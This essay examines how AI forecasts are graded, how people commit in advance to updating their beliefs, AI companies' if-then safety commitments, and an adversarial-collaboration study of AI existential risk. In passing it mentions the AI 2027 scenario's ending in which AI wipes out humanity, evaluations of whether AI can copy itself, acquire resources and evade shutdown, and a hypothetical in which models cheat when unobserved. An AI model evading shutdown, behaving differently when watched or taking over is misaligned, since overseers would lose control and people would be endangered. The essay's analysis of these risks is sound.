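*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI could automate programming and then become superintelligent during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity. The scenario contains many checkable claims about test scores, revenue and computing power. In early 2026, Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo graded the claims for 2025. They expressed each result as a pace, where 50 percent means that events moved half as fast as in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65 percent and finds most of the qualitative predictions on schedule.

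OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. Other grades depended on choices that the graders made after they knew the results:

| Decision | Harsher choice | More generous choice |
|---|---|---|
| How to average the predictions | By category: 58–66% | One by one: mean 75%, median 84% |
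| Which forecast of coding ability to use | The graph as published: 66% | The underlying model, without the graph's error: 104% |
| Which score on a programming test to count | 74.5 points: 19% of the predicted gain | 80 points: 62% of the predicted gain |

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on the programming test, SWE-bench Verified, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 74.5 percent and called progress surprisingly slow. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), put the same model's score at 80 percent and called the forecast remarkably close. The figures probably differ because the first is the model's score on one attempt and the second is its score with extra computing time to try several. *AI 2027* did not specify which kind of score it was predicting.

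The authors graded themselves more harshly than the outsider did. They also averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do. Averaging this way lowered their grade. Their strictness is to their credit, but their own timelines had lengthened during 2025, so a low grade for the scenario agreed with what they had come to believe.

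By August 2026, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had revised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, with Kokotajlo using about 75. Progress may have sped up, but the rise from 65 to 75 percent doesn't measure an acceleration, because the two figures come from different lists. The update dropped the mid-2025 test scores, including the disappointing one, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It also left out a prediction about China's largest AI company for lack of data. Removing old items is reasonable if the aim is to estimate the current pace, and the update disclosed every change.

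The forecasters' biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase. They wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. They may well be right, but a forecaster could say the same after any failed prediction, and naming a measure in advance is meant to prevent that.

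Kokotajlo uses the grade to update his forecasts. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, AI would take over programming at the leading companies in mid-2027, and at 60 percent, in early 2028. He was struck that three other methods gave nearly the same answer, and became somewhat more confident. The authors admit that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose the numbers for those methods, though they tried not to look at the results first.

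None of these grades can be turned into a Brier score, because the scenario gives one path without a probability for each step. A reader can see that events moved more slowly than in the scenario, but not whether the authors were overconfident.

### Two skeptics' scorecards

Gary Marcus, the skeptic who bet against Brundage, posted seven short predictions for 2024. Marcus (2025), in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, judged them "pretty much right on the money," with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3 model. At Marcus's request, a critic then graded the same predictions and gave him 3.25 out of 7.

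Marcus and the critic disagreed mainly about what the predictions meant. Marcus had forecast "no massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)." The critic marked this false because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024. Marcus replied that he had named GPT-5 as the standard and that no GPT-5 had appeared. He had also predicted 7 to 10 models as good as GPT-4, and the critic counted more than 20. Marcus thought he deserved credit for foreseeing the increase when very few such models existed. Another prediction, "modest lasting corporate adoption," could mean that adoption would be modest and would last, or that it would not last very well. Marcus accused the critic of motivated reasoning, some readers took Marcus's side, and the critic allowed that a score of 4 would also be defensible. Probably no grader could have settled the matter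 with wording this ambiguous.

For 2025 Marcus published a longer list of 25 predictions, sorted by how confident he was. One was that no single system would solve more than 4 of the 10 tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of the year. Taylor marked it correct, but it was the only one she graded. One of Marcus's readers had reworded some of the predictions as an optimist might, which showed how little they ruled out. In the reworded version, up to four of the tasks could be solved in 2025, and AGI could arrive as soon as 2026.

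Marcus was also highly confident that AGI would not arrive in 2025. He was right, and Elon Musk, whom he had challenged to bet on it, was wrong. But a registered prediction tests a view only against people who expected something else, and *AI 2027* did not predict AGI in 2025 either, so the result does not favor Marcus over Kokotajlo.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a much longer record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight. Brooks (2025) recalls promising to review them every year until 2050, to hold himself accountable. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction is correct whether the event happens a year after the date or never, so it can expose excessive optimism but not excessive pessimism about what comes later.

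In the summer of 2026, Brooks settled seven of his predictions before their dates (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026). Some were easy to settle. He had predicted that electric cars would not make up 30 percent of US car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5 percent. But settling early can distort a record if forecasters do it more readily for successes than for failures. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a prediction conceded early. The forecaster had predicted that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. He decided months early that AI had proved him wrong, then found that the result was more ambiguous than he had assumed.

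Brooks uses more judgment in scoring his predictions about driverless taxis. In early 2025 he introduced a category he calls "hemming and hawing," for technology that looks like what he said would take longer but works differently from how people expected. He puts the taxi company Waymo there because remote staff can give its cars instructions. He relaxes that standard for his prediction that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 large US cities before 2028. He now counts Waymo's cars, which makes no difference because the company expects to reach only about ten cities in 2026. He does not relax it for his prediction that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up points before 2032. If he did, Waymo would probably have proved him wrong already.

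Brooks discloses all of this, and his objection to calling Waymo driverless is serious. His reviews have also made him more skeptical, and he now calls some of his own dates wildly optimistic.

### Missing predictions and outside graders

An author who publishes and grades every prediction can still be biased, but readers can redo the grading. The yearly State of AI Report (2026) does this for its own forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. That is a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for the partial hits. It is unclear how good that is, because the forecasts have no probabilities to show how bold they were.

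Selection can also happen after publication, when readers decide whose old predictions to remember. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a forecast of AI through 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got it all right, then lists several exceptions, such as AI-generated propaganda that did not materialize. That assessment came from a colleague who had worked with him on *AI 2027*. The forecast was unusually good, but if 20 people write such forecasts and each has a 10 percent chance of a striking success, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will succeed, and people will cite that one.

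Taylor's yearly collection is less exposed to this because she includes both camps and reports her own failures, including underestimating how quickly language models would improve. Most of the predictions about 2025 she graded overestimated progress. But she warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive, so her sample cannot show that AI forecasters in general are too optimistic.

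An outside grader has no stake in the forecaster being right, but may have a reputation that depends on the forecaster being wrong. Marcus's critic rated recent progress far more highly than Marcus did. Outsiders are not always stricter, as the reviewer of *AI 2027* showed. They help most if they make commitments too. *Situational Awareness* (2026), an outside scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts, lists what would lead its author to change the grades.

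The predictions most relevant to danger remain the hardest to grade. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that the authors could score test results and revenue rigorously, but that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes wrong. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by a critic of the AI 2027 scenario, begins with the prediction that "nothing particularly scary happens." Two honest people could look back on the same two years and disagree about whether that was correct.

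Brundage wrote in 2025 that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, seemed likely to arrive that year. Taylor marked this "likely false" because she saw no strong indication that it had happened. But his prediction was only about capability, and AI can be capable of such harm for some time before anyone uses it that way. To make his claim scorable, he would have had to name a test and the result that would count as dangerous.

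## Stating in advance what evidence would change one's mind

A registered prediction records what someone expects to happen, but it doesn't commit her to any conclusion if she is wrong. She makes a stronger commitment if she states in advance what she would believe after each possible result. Christiano came close to this when he wrote how much an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040. Readers couldn't have learned this from his forecast of the medal alone.

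### Why the possible answers must balance

Call the event that people ultimately care about *U*, and a nearer event that they will be able to observe *C*. P(*U*|*C*) is the probability a person would give to *U* if she learned that *C* had happened. If her beliefs are consistent, her present belief is the average of her possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one:

P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U*|*C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U*|not *C*)

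Christiano said only what he would believe if the medal was won, but this rule lets us calculate what he should believe if it wasn't. If the medal had an 8 percent chance and would have moved him from 25 percent to 40 percent, its absence should have moved him to about 23.7 percent, because 0.08 × 40 + 0.92 × 23.7 ≈ 25. This change is small because he already expected no medal.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the 2024 report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on the follow-up to the XPT, gives two examples in which *U* is an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The report defines an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that leaves under a million people or less than $1 trillion in yearly output. The person in each example has a different test event in mind.

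| Person | Belief now | Chance of the test event | Belief if it happens | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Skeptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

The concerned person's estimate has a 20 percent chance of falling by 18.8 points and an 80 percent chance of rising by 4.7. Multiplying each chance by the size of its change gives 3.76 in both cases, so she expects no change on average. The same is true of the skeptic and anyone who follows the rule.

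Nobody can reasonably expect every result to favor her view. Suppose someone worried about AI puts the risk at 25 percent. She says a failed safety test would raise her estimate to 35 percent, but a pass would leave it at 25 because companies can game the tests. If she thinks the two results are equally likely, she should expect her estimate to average 30 percent after the test, so it should be 30 percent already. If a pass wouldn't change her estimate, a failure shouldn't either. A skeptic who would blame a failure on the test but accept a pass as proof of safety makes the same mistake in the other direction.

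One skeptic in the study noticed this unaided. The participant had put the risk at one in 100 million, then guessed that there was an even chance of revising that forecast within seven years, almost certainly upward. The participant concluded that the forecast was too low and decided to raise it tenfold, then settled on one in a million after more private debate. But the inconsistency did not show which estimate was wrong, and the participant could also have resolved it by judging a revision less likely.

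The rule also limits how much a skeptic can honestly promise to change her estimate. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't expect more than a 10 percent chance of ending up above 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of reaching 1 percent already averages out to 0.1 percent. A skeptic who says that a likely result would barely change her estimate may therefore be consistent.

Rosenberg and colleagues checked 647 sets of answers and asked people to revise those that broke the rule, after which only six still did. But participants gave only P(*U*), P(*C*) and P(*U*|*C*), and the researchers calculated from these what each person ought to believe if the event did not happen. Half of each commitment was therefore a calculated number that the person may never have seen or agreed to.

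### What a commitment is worth

A dramatic promise can commit someone to almost nothing. The median skeptic would have gone from 0.1 percent to 1 percent if an AI, acting on its own, swung a democratic election by 2030, but gave this a 0.3 percent chance of happening. Value of information is a measure that takes such long odds into account. It is how much learning the answer to a question is expected to move one person's belief:

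VOI = P(*C*) × *D*(P(*U*|*C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × *D*(P(*U*|not *C*), P(*U*))

The distance from an old belief *b* to a new belief *a* is *D*(*a*, *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)). It is the improvement a person would expect in her logarithmic score on *U* from using her new belief instead of her old one. The calculation measures how far each possible answer would move her and weights that distance by how likely she thinks the answer is.

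Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent is often more significant than one from 15 to 18. But their formula gives the second move nearly nine times the value of the first. The order reverses when they divide a question's value by the value of learning whether *U* will happen, which is the most that anyone could learn. By that standard, the concerned person's test in the table is worth about 5 percent of certainty and the skeptic's almost 10 percent. At least half the participants in each camp had a question that good. Even so, the median participant's best available question would leave more than 90 percent of the uncertainty unresolved.

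A question's value to a person depends on how likely they think the event is, so a low value doesn't always mean a closed mind. One question was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median skeptic gave this a 1 percent chance, so the question had very little value to skeptics. Replacing the skeptics' probabilities for the event with the concerned group's raises the question's median value to skeptics more than a hundredfold.

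The choice of question matters a good deal. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and forecasters about what would change their minds and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then rated a selection of these against the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The group of raters was small, but the result suggests that the milestones people argue about most are often not the ones that would change their minds.

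### Do people update as they said they would?

There is some reason to doubt that people can say in advance how evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the concerned group how likely they would think existential catastrophe was if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median answer was 37 percent. When the same people spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17 percent, lower than most of their initial estimates, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent. Perhaps some of them had come to think that a disaster would frighten governments into acting. Whatever the reason, answers that change this much with another fifty minutes' thought are a poor guide to what people will believe in 2030.

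People may also have different events in mind when they make these promises. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a skeptic imagines a trivial incident that meets the resolution criteria. They would give different answers now, even if they might agree about an incident that actually happened.

Three concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, one of them from 60 percent to 30, and cited the growing attention to AI risk among politicians and the public. Yet people in that group had often said that particular policies would hardly change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think this looks inconsistent, but these participants may have been reacting to a change in the general mood rather than to any policy on the list. If so, the list left out the evidence that changed their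 estimates.

The most direct test comes from psychology. In *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021), 1,096 psychologists read summaries of published findings and estimated the probability that each effect was real, meaning larger than a trivial size. A randomly chosen group also read other researchers' plans to repeat the studies and said what they would believe after each of six possible results. Between 12 and 18 months later, the psychologists saw the actual results, without a reminder of their earlier estimates. The last column shows what they should have believed if they fully trusted the new evidence and combined it correctly with their earlier views.

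| New evidence | Original belief | Promised belief | Actual belief | Calculated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the effect | 63% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| For the effect | 68% | 70% | 80% | 97% |

On average, the psychologists moved slightly further than they had said they would, in both directions. The changes they had promised were too small, and holding them to those promises would have left them further from the calculated answer. Some of the gap between their beliefs and the calculation may be reasonable, since a psychologist who sees flaws in the new study should discount it. But even when they gave the new study the highest marks for quality and similarity to the original, they stopped at 17 percent, while the calculation gave 4 percent.

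These are averages, so they could hide many broken promises that cancel out. The psychologists were also judging a few findings assigned to them, and probably few had careers that depended on the answer. McDiarmid asked how much they wanted each finding to hold up. Among people who started equally confident, those who wanted it more lowered their confidence only very slightly less. It is hard to say how someone who has argued about AI for a decade would compare.

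An experiment on a more personal subject, *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation* (Kozakiewicz, 2024), found a clearer difference between judging evidence in advance and judging it after seeing it. Participants took an IQ test, and each then saw a number from 1 (the top tenth) to 10. The number was equally likely to come from a source that always gave the person's true rank or from one that picked at random, and participants had to judge which. Those who saw a 1, 2 or 3 rated the truthful source about 10 percentage points more likely than those who saw a worse number. A control group judged all ten numbers as hypothetical cases and did not favor the better ones.

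So the bias seems to arise when people receive the news, which is the best experimental reason for deciding early what a result will mean. However, the experiment compared different people, so it doesn't show that someone who had written down her judgment would stick to it after seeing a flattering number. Kozakiewicz also made the first group consider every possible number one by one, and they still favored the good ones, so merely thinking through the possibilities may offer little protection.

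People may weigh evidence more evenly if they expect to learn the truth soon. In *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, Drobner (2022) gave people information about their performance on an IQ test. Those who expected never to learn how they had done gave more weight to good news than to bad, while those who expected to find out immediately treated the two alike. Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reproduced these results and found no coding errors, though this doesn't rule out an unusual sample.

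Beliefs about catastrophe by 2100 are closer to the first condition. Each participant in the AI study gave three numbers, and only the probability of the test event can be scored by 2030. Researchers can still ask the same people again once the test outcomes are known, as McCaslin and colleagues propose. Until then, nobody knows whether forecasters of AI risk change their minds as they said they would.

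### If-then commitments

AI companies have applied the same idea to their own conduct in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for handling dangerous capabilities. In an if-then commitment, a company agrees to take a specific action if a model reaches a specific capability. In a hypothetical example, a company promises that if a model can break into well-defended computer systems without human help, the company will not release it until outside testers have tried and failed to get past the safeguards. The company thus decides which result counts as dangerous before anyone knows whom the result will hurt. People who disagree about AI can sign the same rule, since a manager who thinks such a model is twenty years away gives up little by agreeing.

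For the same reason, her signature is weak evidence that the company will comply. Like the skeptic's promise about a stolen election, the commitment is easy to make while its trigger looks remote, and the company faces the full burden only when a model gets close to the trigger.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, before the pledge had forced a pause, the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge therefore no longer applies when it would be hardest to keep, because a company loses the most from pausing when the race is close.

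On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, a threshold in its Preparedness Framework. It had warned in August that it could not rule this out, and according to Reuters, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), it paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Crossing the threshold led OpenAI to restrict Astra rather than halt it. Two days after the designation, it began releasing the model to selected customers, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

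This counts against the most cynical prediction, that a company will never find its own product over the threshold. The finding was in some way against OpenAI's interests, though calling a model dangerously capable also advertises its capability. And OpenAI judged both whether Astra had crossed the threshold and whether the restrictions were enough. A company could concede that a model is dangerous but judge the safeguards leniently, just as the bias of Khanna and Sood's respondents moved to the question that nobody was checking.

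### When the party that pays is also the judge

Suppose, using invented figures, that declaring a threshold crossed would cost a company $1 billion in delayed sales. Clearing a dangerous model would do $50 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $5 billion. If the company considers only its own losses, it should declare the threshold crossed when it puts the chance that the model is dangerous above 20 percent. If it counted everyone's losses, it would do so above 2 percent. Employees who sincerely put the chance at 10 percent could clear the model without lying.

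Motivated reasoning can make this worse by lowering the estimate itself. The company also decides which tests to run, how hard to push the model to reveal what it can do, and when to stop looking. Each choice can be defensible even if they all shift the estimate in the same direction.

A numerical threshold leaves less room for this, but a number chosen years ahead can be wrong. The people who write a rule haven't seen the models it will govern, and some will pick a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing. A company that discovers this should change the rule, even if the new rule is looser. There is also a serious argument for Anthropic's change. If a less careful rival is close behind, a pause may give it the lead without making anyone safer.

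Asking what a company has learned since it wrote a rule helps distinguish a revision from an evasion. Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made its pledge, so their existence was not new information. It may have learned since then that rivals and governments would not follow its example, which would be a better reason to change the pledge. A company that loosens a rule for that reason could also state what evidence would lead it to restore the rule, giving outsiders a new commitment to check.

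The timing of a change to a threshold also matters, because a company can't know whether the change will help it until it has tested its new model.

One loosening of a company's rules is weak evidence of bad faith, but a series is stronger evidence. Suppose a company revising honestly loosens its rules in half of its revisions, and a company looking for a way out does so in 95 percent. One loosening then multiplies the odds that the company is looking for a way out by 1.9, and four in a row multiply them by about 13. The second figure is somewhat too high if all four loosenings have the same good cause. Readers could judge better if the company applied both the old and new rules to its next model and published both results. This would show which decisions the revision had changed.

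## Adversarial collaboration between skeptics and the concerned

A company that enforces its own safety rule both chooses the test and judges the result. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree share that work by designing a study together and agreeing on the test before anyone knows the results.

### Agreeing on a test before the results

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was the best-known champion of adversarial collaboration. In the form he and his colleagues promoted, opponents choose a test and a neutral arbiter, state their predictions, and agree on how to report the results, all before collecting any data.

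Suppose Ana thinks that safety training mostly teaches AI models to behave well when someone is watching, while Ben thinks it improves their behavior generally. If they worked separately, Ana could pick tasks that tempt models to cheat, Ben could pick tasks on which models rarely cheat, and both could publish results that confirmed what they already believed. In an adversarial collaboration, they list possible tasks and keep only those that both consider fair. Ana predicts that a trained model will cheat on at least 10 percent of the tasks when nothing suggests that anyone is watching, and Ben predicts less than 2 percent. They also write down what each would conclude if the rate were 5 percent. An arbiter whom both trust runs the analysis, and they promise to publish the result whatever it is.

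Ana can't choose a measure that favors her view, because Ben would object. Neither of them can try different analyses until one gives the result they want, or withhold a disappointing result, and the loser will find it harder to explain the result away. Preregistration gives some of the same protection, but a researcher who registers a plan on her own can still choose a biased test in good faith, which an opponent would have a reason to notice.

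Adversarial collaboration leaves some biases in place. If the skeptic and the concerned researcher share an assumption, neither will challenge it, and if both benefit when the public takes AI seriously, neither has a reason to ask whether the subject deserves less attention. Participation is also voluntary, and someone who suspects that her theory would fail has a good reason to decline. After months of working together, the collaborators may write a polite compromise even if the evidence favors one of them.

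A collaboration could lead opponents to agree or show them more precisely where they disagree. Neither outcome by itself makes their beliefs more accurate.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

After Karger and colleagues found that neither side of the XPT had substantially persuaded the other, Rosenberg and colleagues tried a more intensive format with fewer people. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent.

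Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, usually with a moderator. They summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of the argument took place on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when people became combative. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the organizers turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

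The project paid people for up to ten hours of work a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most the project would pay for, and the median concerned participant worked 31. The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median at start | Range at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001–3% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
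| Concerned | 25% | 4–65% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 points to 19.9, but there is little sign that the opponents persuaded each other. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six credited the growing response to AI risk outside the project. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, which could have come from the debate. One moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. (A sixth raised an estimate only to correct a typing error.)

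GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to react. The project had no comparison group of similar people who didn't debate, so nobody can say how much the estimates would have changed without the debate.

### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations, one of which was that the camps did not understand each other. To check, the researchers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side, and the two camps' lists largely matched. One skeptic imitated the other camp's irritation, beginning a point on its behalf with "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding." The researchers concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main problem.

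A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned camp's list left out its first argument, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The skeptics' own leading argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. With five independent steps, each at even odds, the probability of catastrophe is about 3 percent if catastrophe requires all five and about 97 percent if survival does. Still, the researchers quote only one concerned participant making the argument about survival, so the skeptics may have left it out because they rarely heard it.

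A second explanation was that the camps expected different things to happen by 2030, and the table shows that they often did. "Risk" is the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 that people said they would give if the event did or did not happen, or that the researchers calculated from their answers. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

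| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Skeptics: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
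| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| The US requires tests of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Knowing what will happen by 2030 would not remove most of the disagreement. The camps were furthest apart on whether the US would require tests, but learning the answer would not change the median estimate in either camp. Faster economic growth, which commentators often treat as a sign of dangerous AI, would not change either median. The question was whether the US economy would grow by at least 4 percent a year, and many participants thought this could happen without AI.

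Each camp's most informative question was whether its own peers would change their minds. If alignment researchers became less worried, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25 percent to 6 percent, while the median skeptic's estimate would not change. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think people would more likely treat a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. In either case, one respected ally changing sides may shift someone's view more than months of argument with an opponent.

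The third explanation, different expectations about the long term, had more support. Both camps thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 (skeptics 90 percent, concerned 88 percent). When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the population and very low well-being, the median skeptic put the chance of at least one at 30 percent and the median concerned participant put it at 40 percent. But the skeptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the concerned group expected it in 2045.

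The skeptics and the concerned disagree partly about when AI will become dangerous, but also about how often AI systems will develop goals that threaten people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median estimate was still 1 percent among the skeptics and 32 percent among the concerned. The skeptics' low estimates therefore didn't depend only on a few people surviving in remote places.

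Several skeptics considered their own estimates alarming, and one wrote that a 1 percent risk is a high risk. Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity than to a 25 percent chance. The two camps may therefore agree more about what to do than about the probabilities. Anyone who designed a remedy only to bring their probabilities together would miss this agreement.

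The last explanation was a difference in worldview. Skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the summary asked whether this group also trusts such arguments on other subjects, because trusting them only about AI might mean making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past must rely on theory, because there is no precedent.

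Another commenter replied that the concerned side is more exposed to bias, because AI safety researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising a risk estimate from 0.1 percent to 2 or 3 percent. That may be true, but superforecasters are known for a method that relies heavily on how often similar things have happened before, and they could also lose standing if it failed on a question this important. The study did not measure either side's motives.

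### Whether an answer would bring two people closer

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated value of information, which concerns one person's beliefs, and value of discrimination, which measures how much the answer to a question should narrow the disagreement between two people. In their example of a nearly perfect question, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and Bob puts it at 40 percent. Both think extinction is very likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but Alice gives the transformation a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 44 percent. Learning whether it happened would therefore resolve almost all of their disagreement.

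The calculation compares the gap between two people now, *G*, with the gap they can expect to have once they know the answer:

narrowing = *G* − [*p* × *G*(yes) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(no)]

Here *G*(yes) and *G*(no) are the gaps after each answer, and *p* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the event (the geometric mean of their odds). The published scores use logarithms to measure each gap as the amount each person would gain by adopting the other's view if the other is right, but percentage points are easier to follow.

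The best question was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. In the pair whose result was typical, a skeptic with the alias Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent, and a concerned participant, Yael, put it at 22.9 percent.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
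|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise probability is 22.2 percent, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. The answer would therefore narrow the 22.7-point gap by about 1 point. Rosenberg and colleagues report 1.2 points, apparently because they calculated a 5.35 percent reduction on their logarithmic scale and applied it to the gap in points. By either figure, more than 90 percent of the gap would remain.

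A positive finding would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. The expected narrowing comes from the more likely negative result, which would make Yael slightly less worried. It also depends on using Blake's lower probability of a positive finding. Yael doesn't expect her own estimate to change on average, so the expected gap stays at 22.7 points if we use her 31.5 percent for *p*. It falls to 20.9 points if we use Blake's 15 percent.

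This question was the best one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents, but for many pairs it would make no difference, and a few would end up further apart. Concerned participants disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. One would raise their estimate of the risk by 10 points because dangerous AI had come sooner than expected. Another would worry slightly less because the finding would show that evaluators were able to catch the behavior.

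The two camps could also dispute whether the event had happened. One skeptic pointed out that a model might only barely have all three abilities, and that a positive finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. A LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the replication criteria confusing. A model built for specialized hardware would be very hard to set up elsewhere, and the reader thought one criterion would take a team of human engineers to meet. An arbiter applying such criteria would have a good deal of discretion, and the losing camp would have grounds to complain.

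A question can also widen a disagreement. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30 percent and would lower it to 15 if the alignment researchers halved their estimates, or raise it to about 34 if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, put the risk at one in a billion and would not change it either way. She gave the researchers a 1 percent chance of halving their estimates and Riley gave them 20, and a compromise between the two is about 5 percent. At that probability, the expected gap between Riley and Claire is about 33 points, 3 more than before. Yet Riley would learn a lot from the answer. Choosing questions that bring opponents together could therefore exclude some of the most informative ones.

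### Who chose the participants

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety work, paid for the study, and its staff recommended or approved the experts on the concerned side. The staff were well placed to find articulate people, but were likely to recommend those whose arguments they already found convincing. Another sponsor might have chosen concerned experts with lower risk estimates or different reasons for concern.

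Most of the teaching was also aimed at the skeptics. Before the project began, the organizers asked them to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's founders, and other material its staff recommended. Most of the skeptics also attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk, some of whom came from the foundation. Any resulting bias should have raised the skeptics' estimates, which makes it more striking that they hardly moved. The concerned participants spent less than half as much time on the project as the skeptics, and it is harder to judge how they would have responded to a similar course in skepticism.

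With 11 people in each camp, one or two different recruits could have changed the medians and the ranking of most questions. The organizers chose skeptics who seemed collaborative and gave good reasons, and looked for collaborative people among the concerned, so unusually stubborn participants are unlikely to explain the failure to agree. It is less clear how the method would work on company executives or public campaigners, who have more to lose.

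### What scientists say about working with opponents

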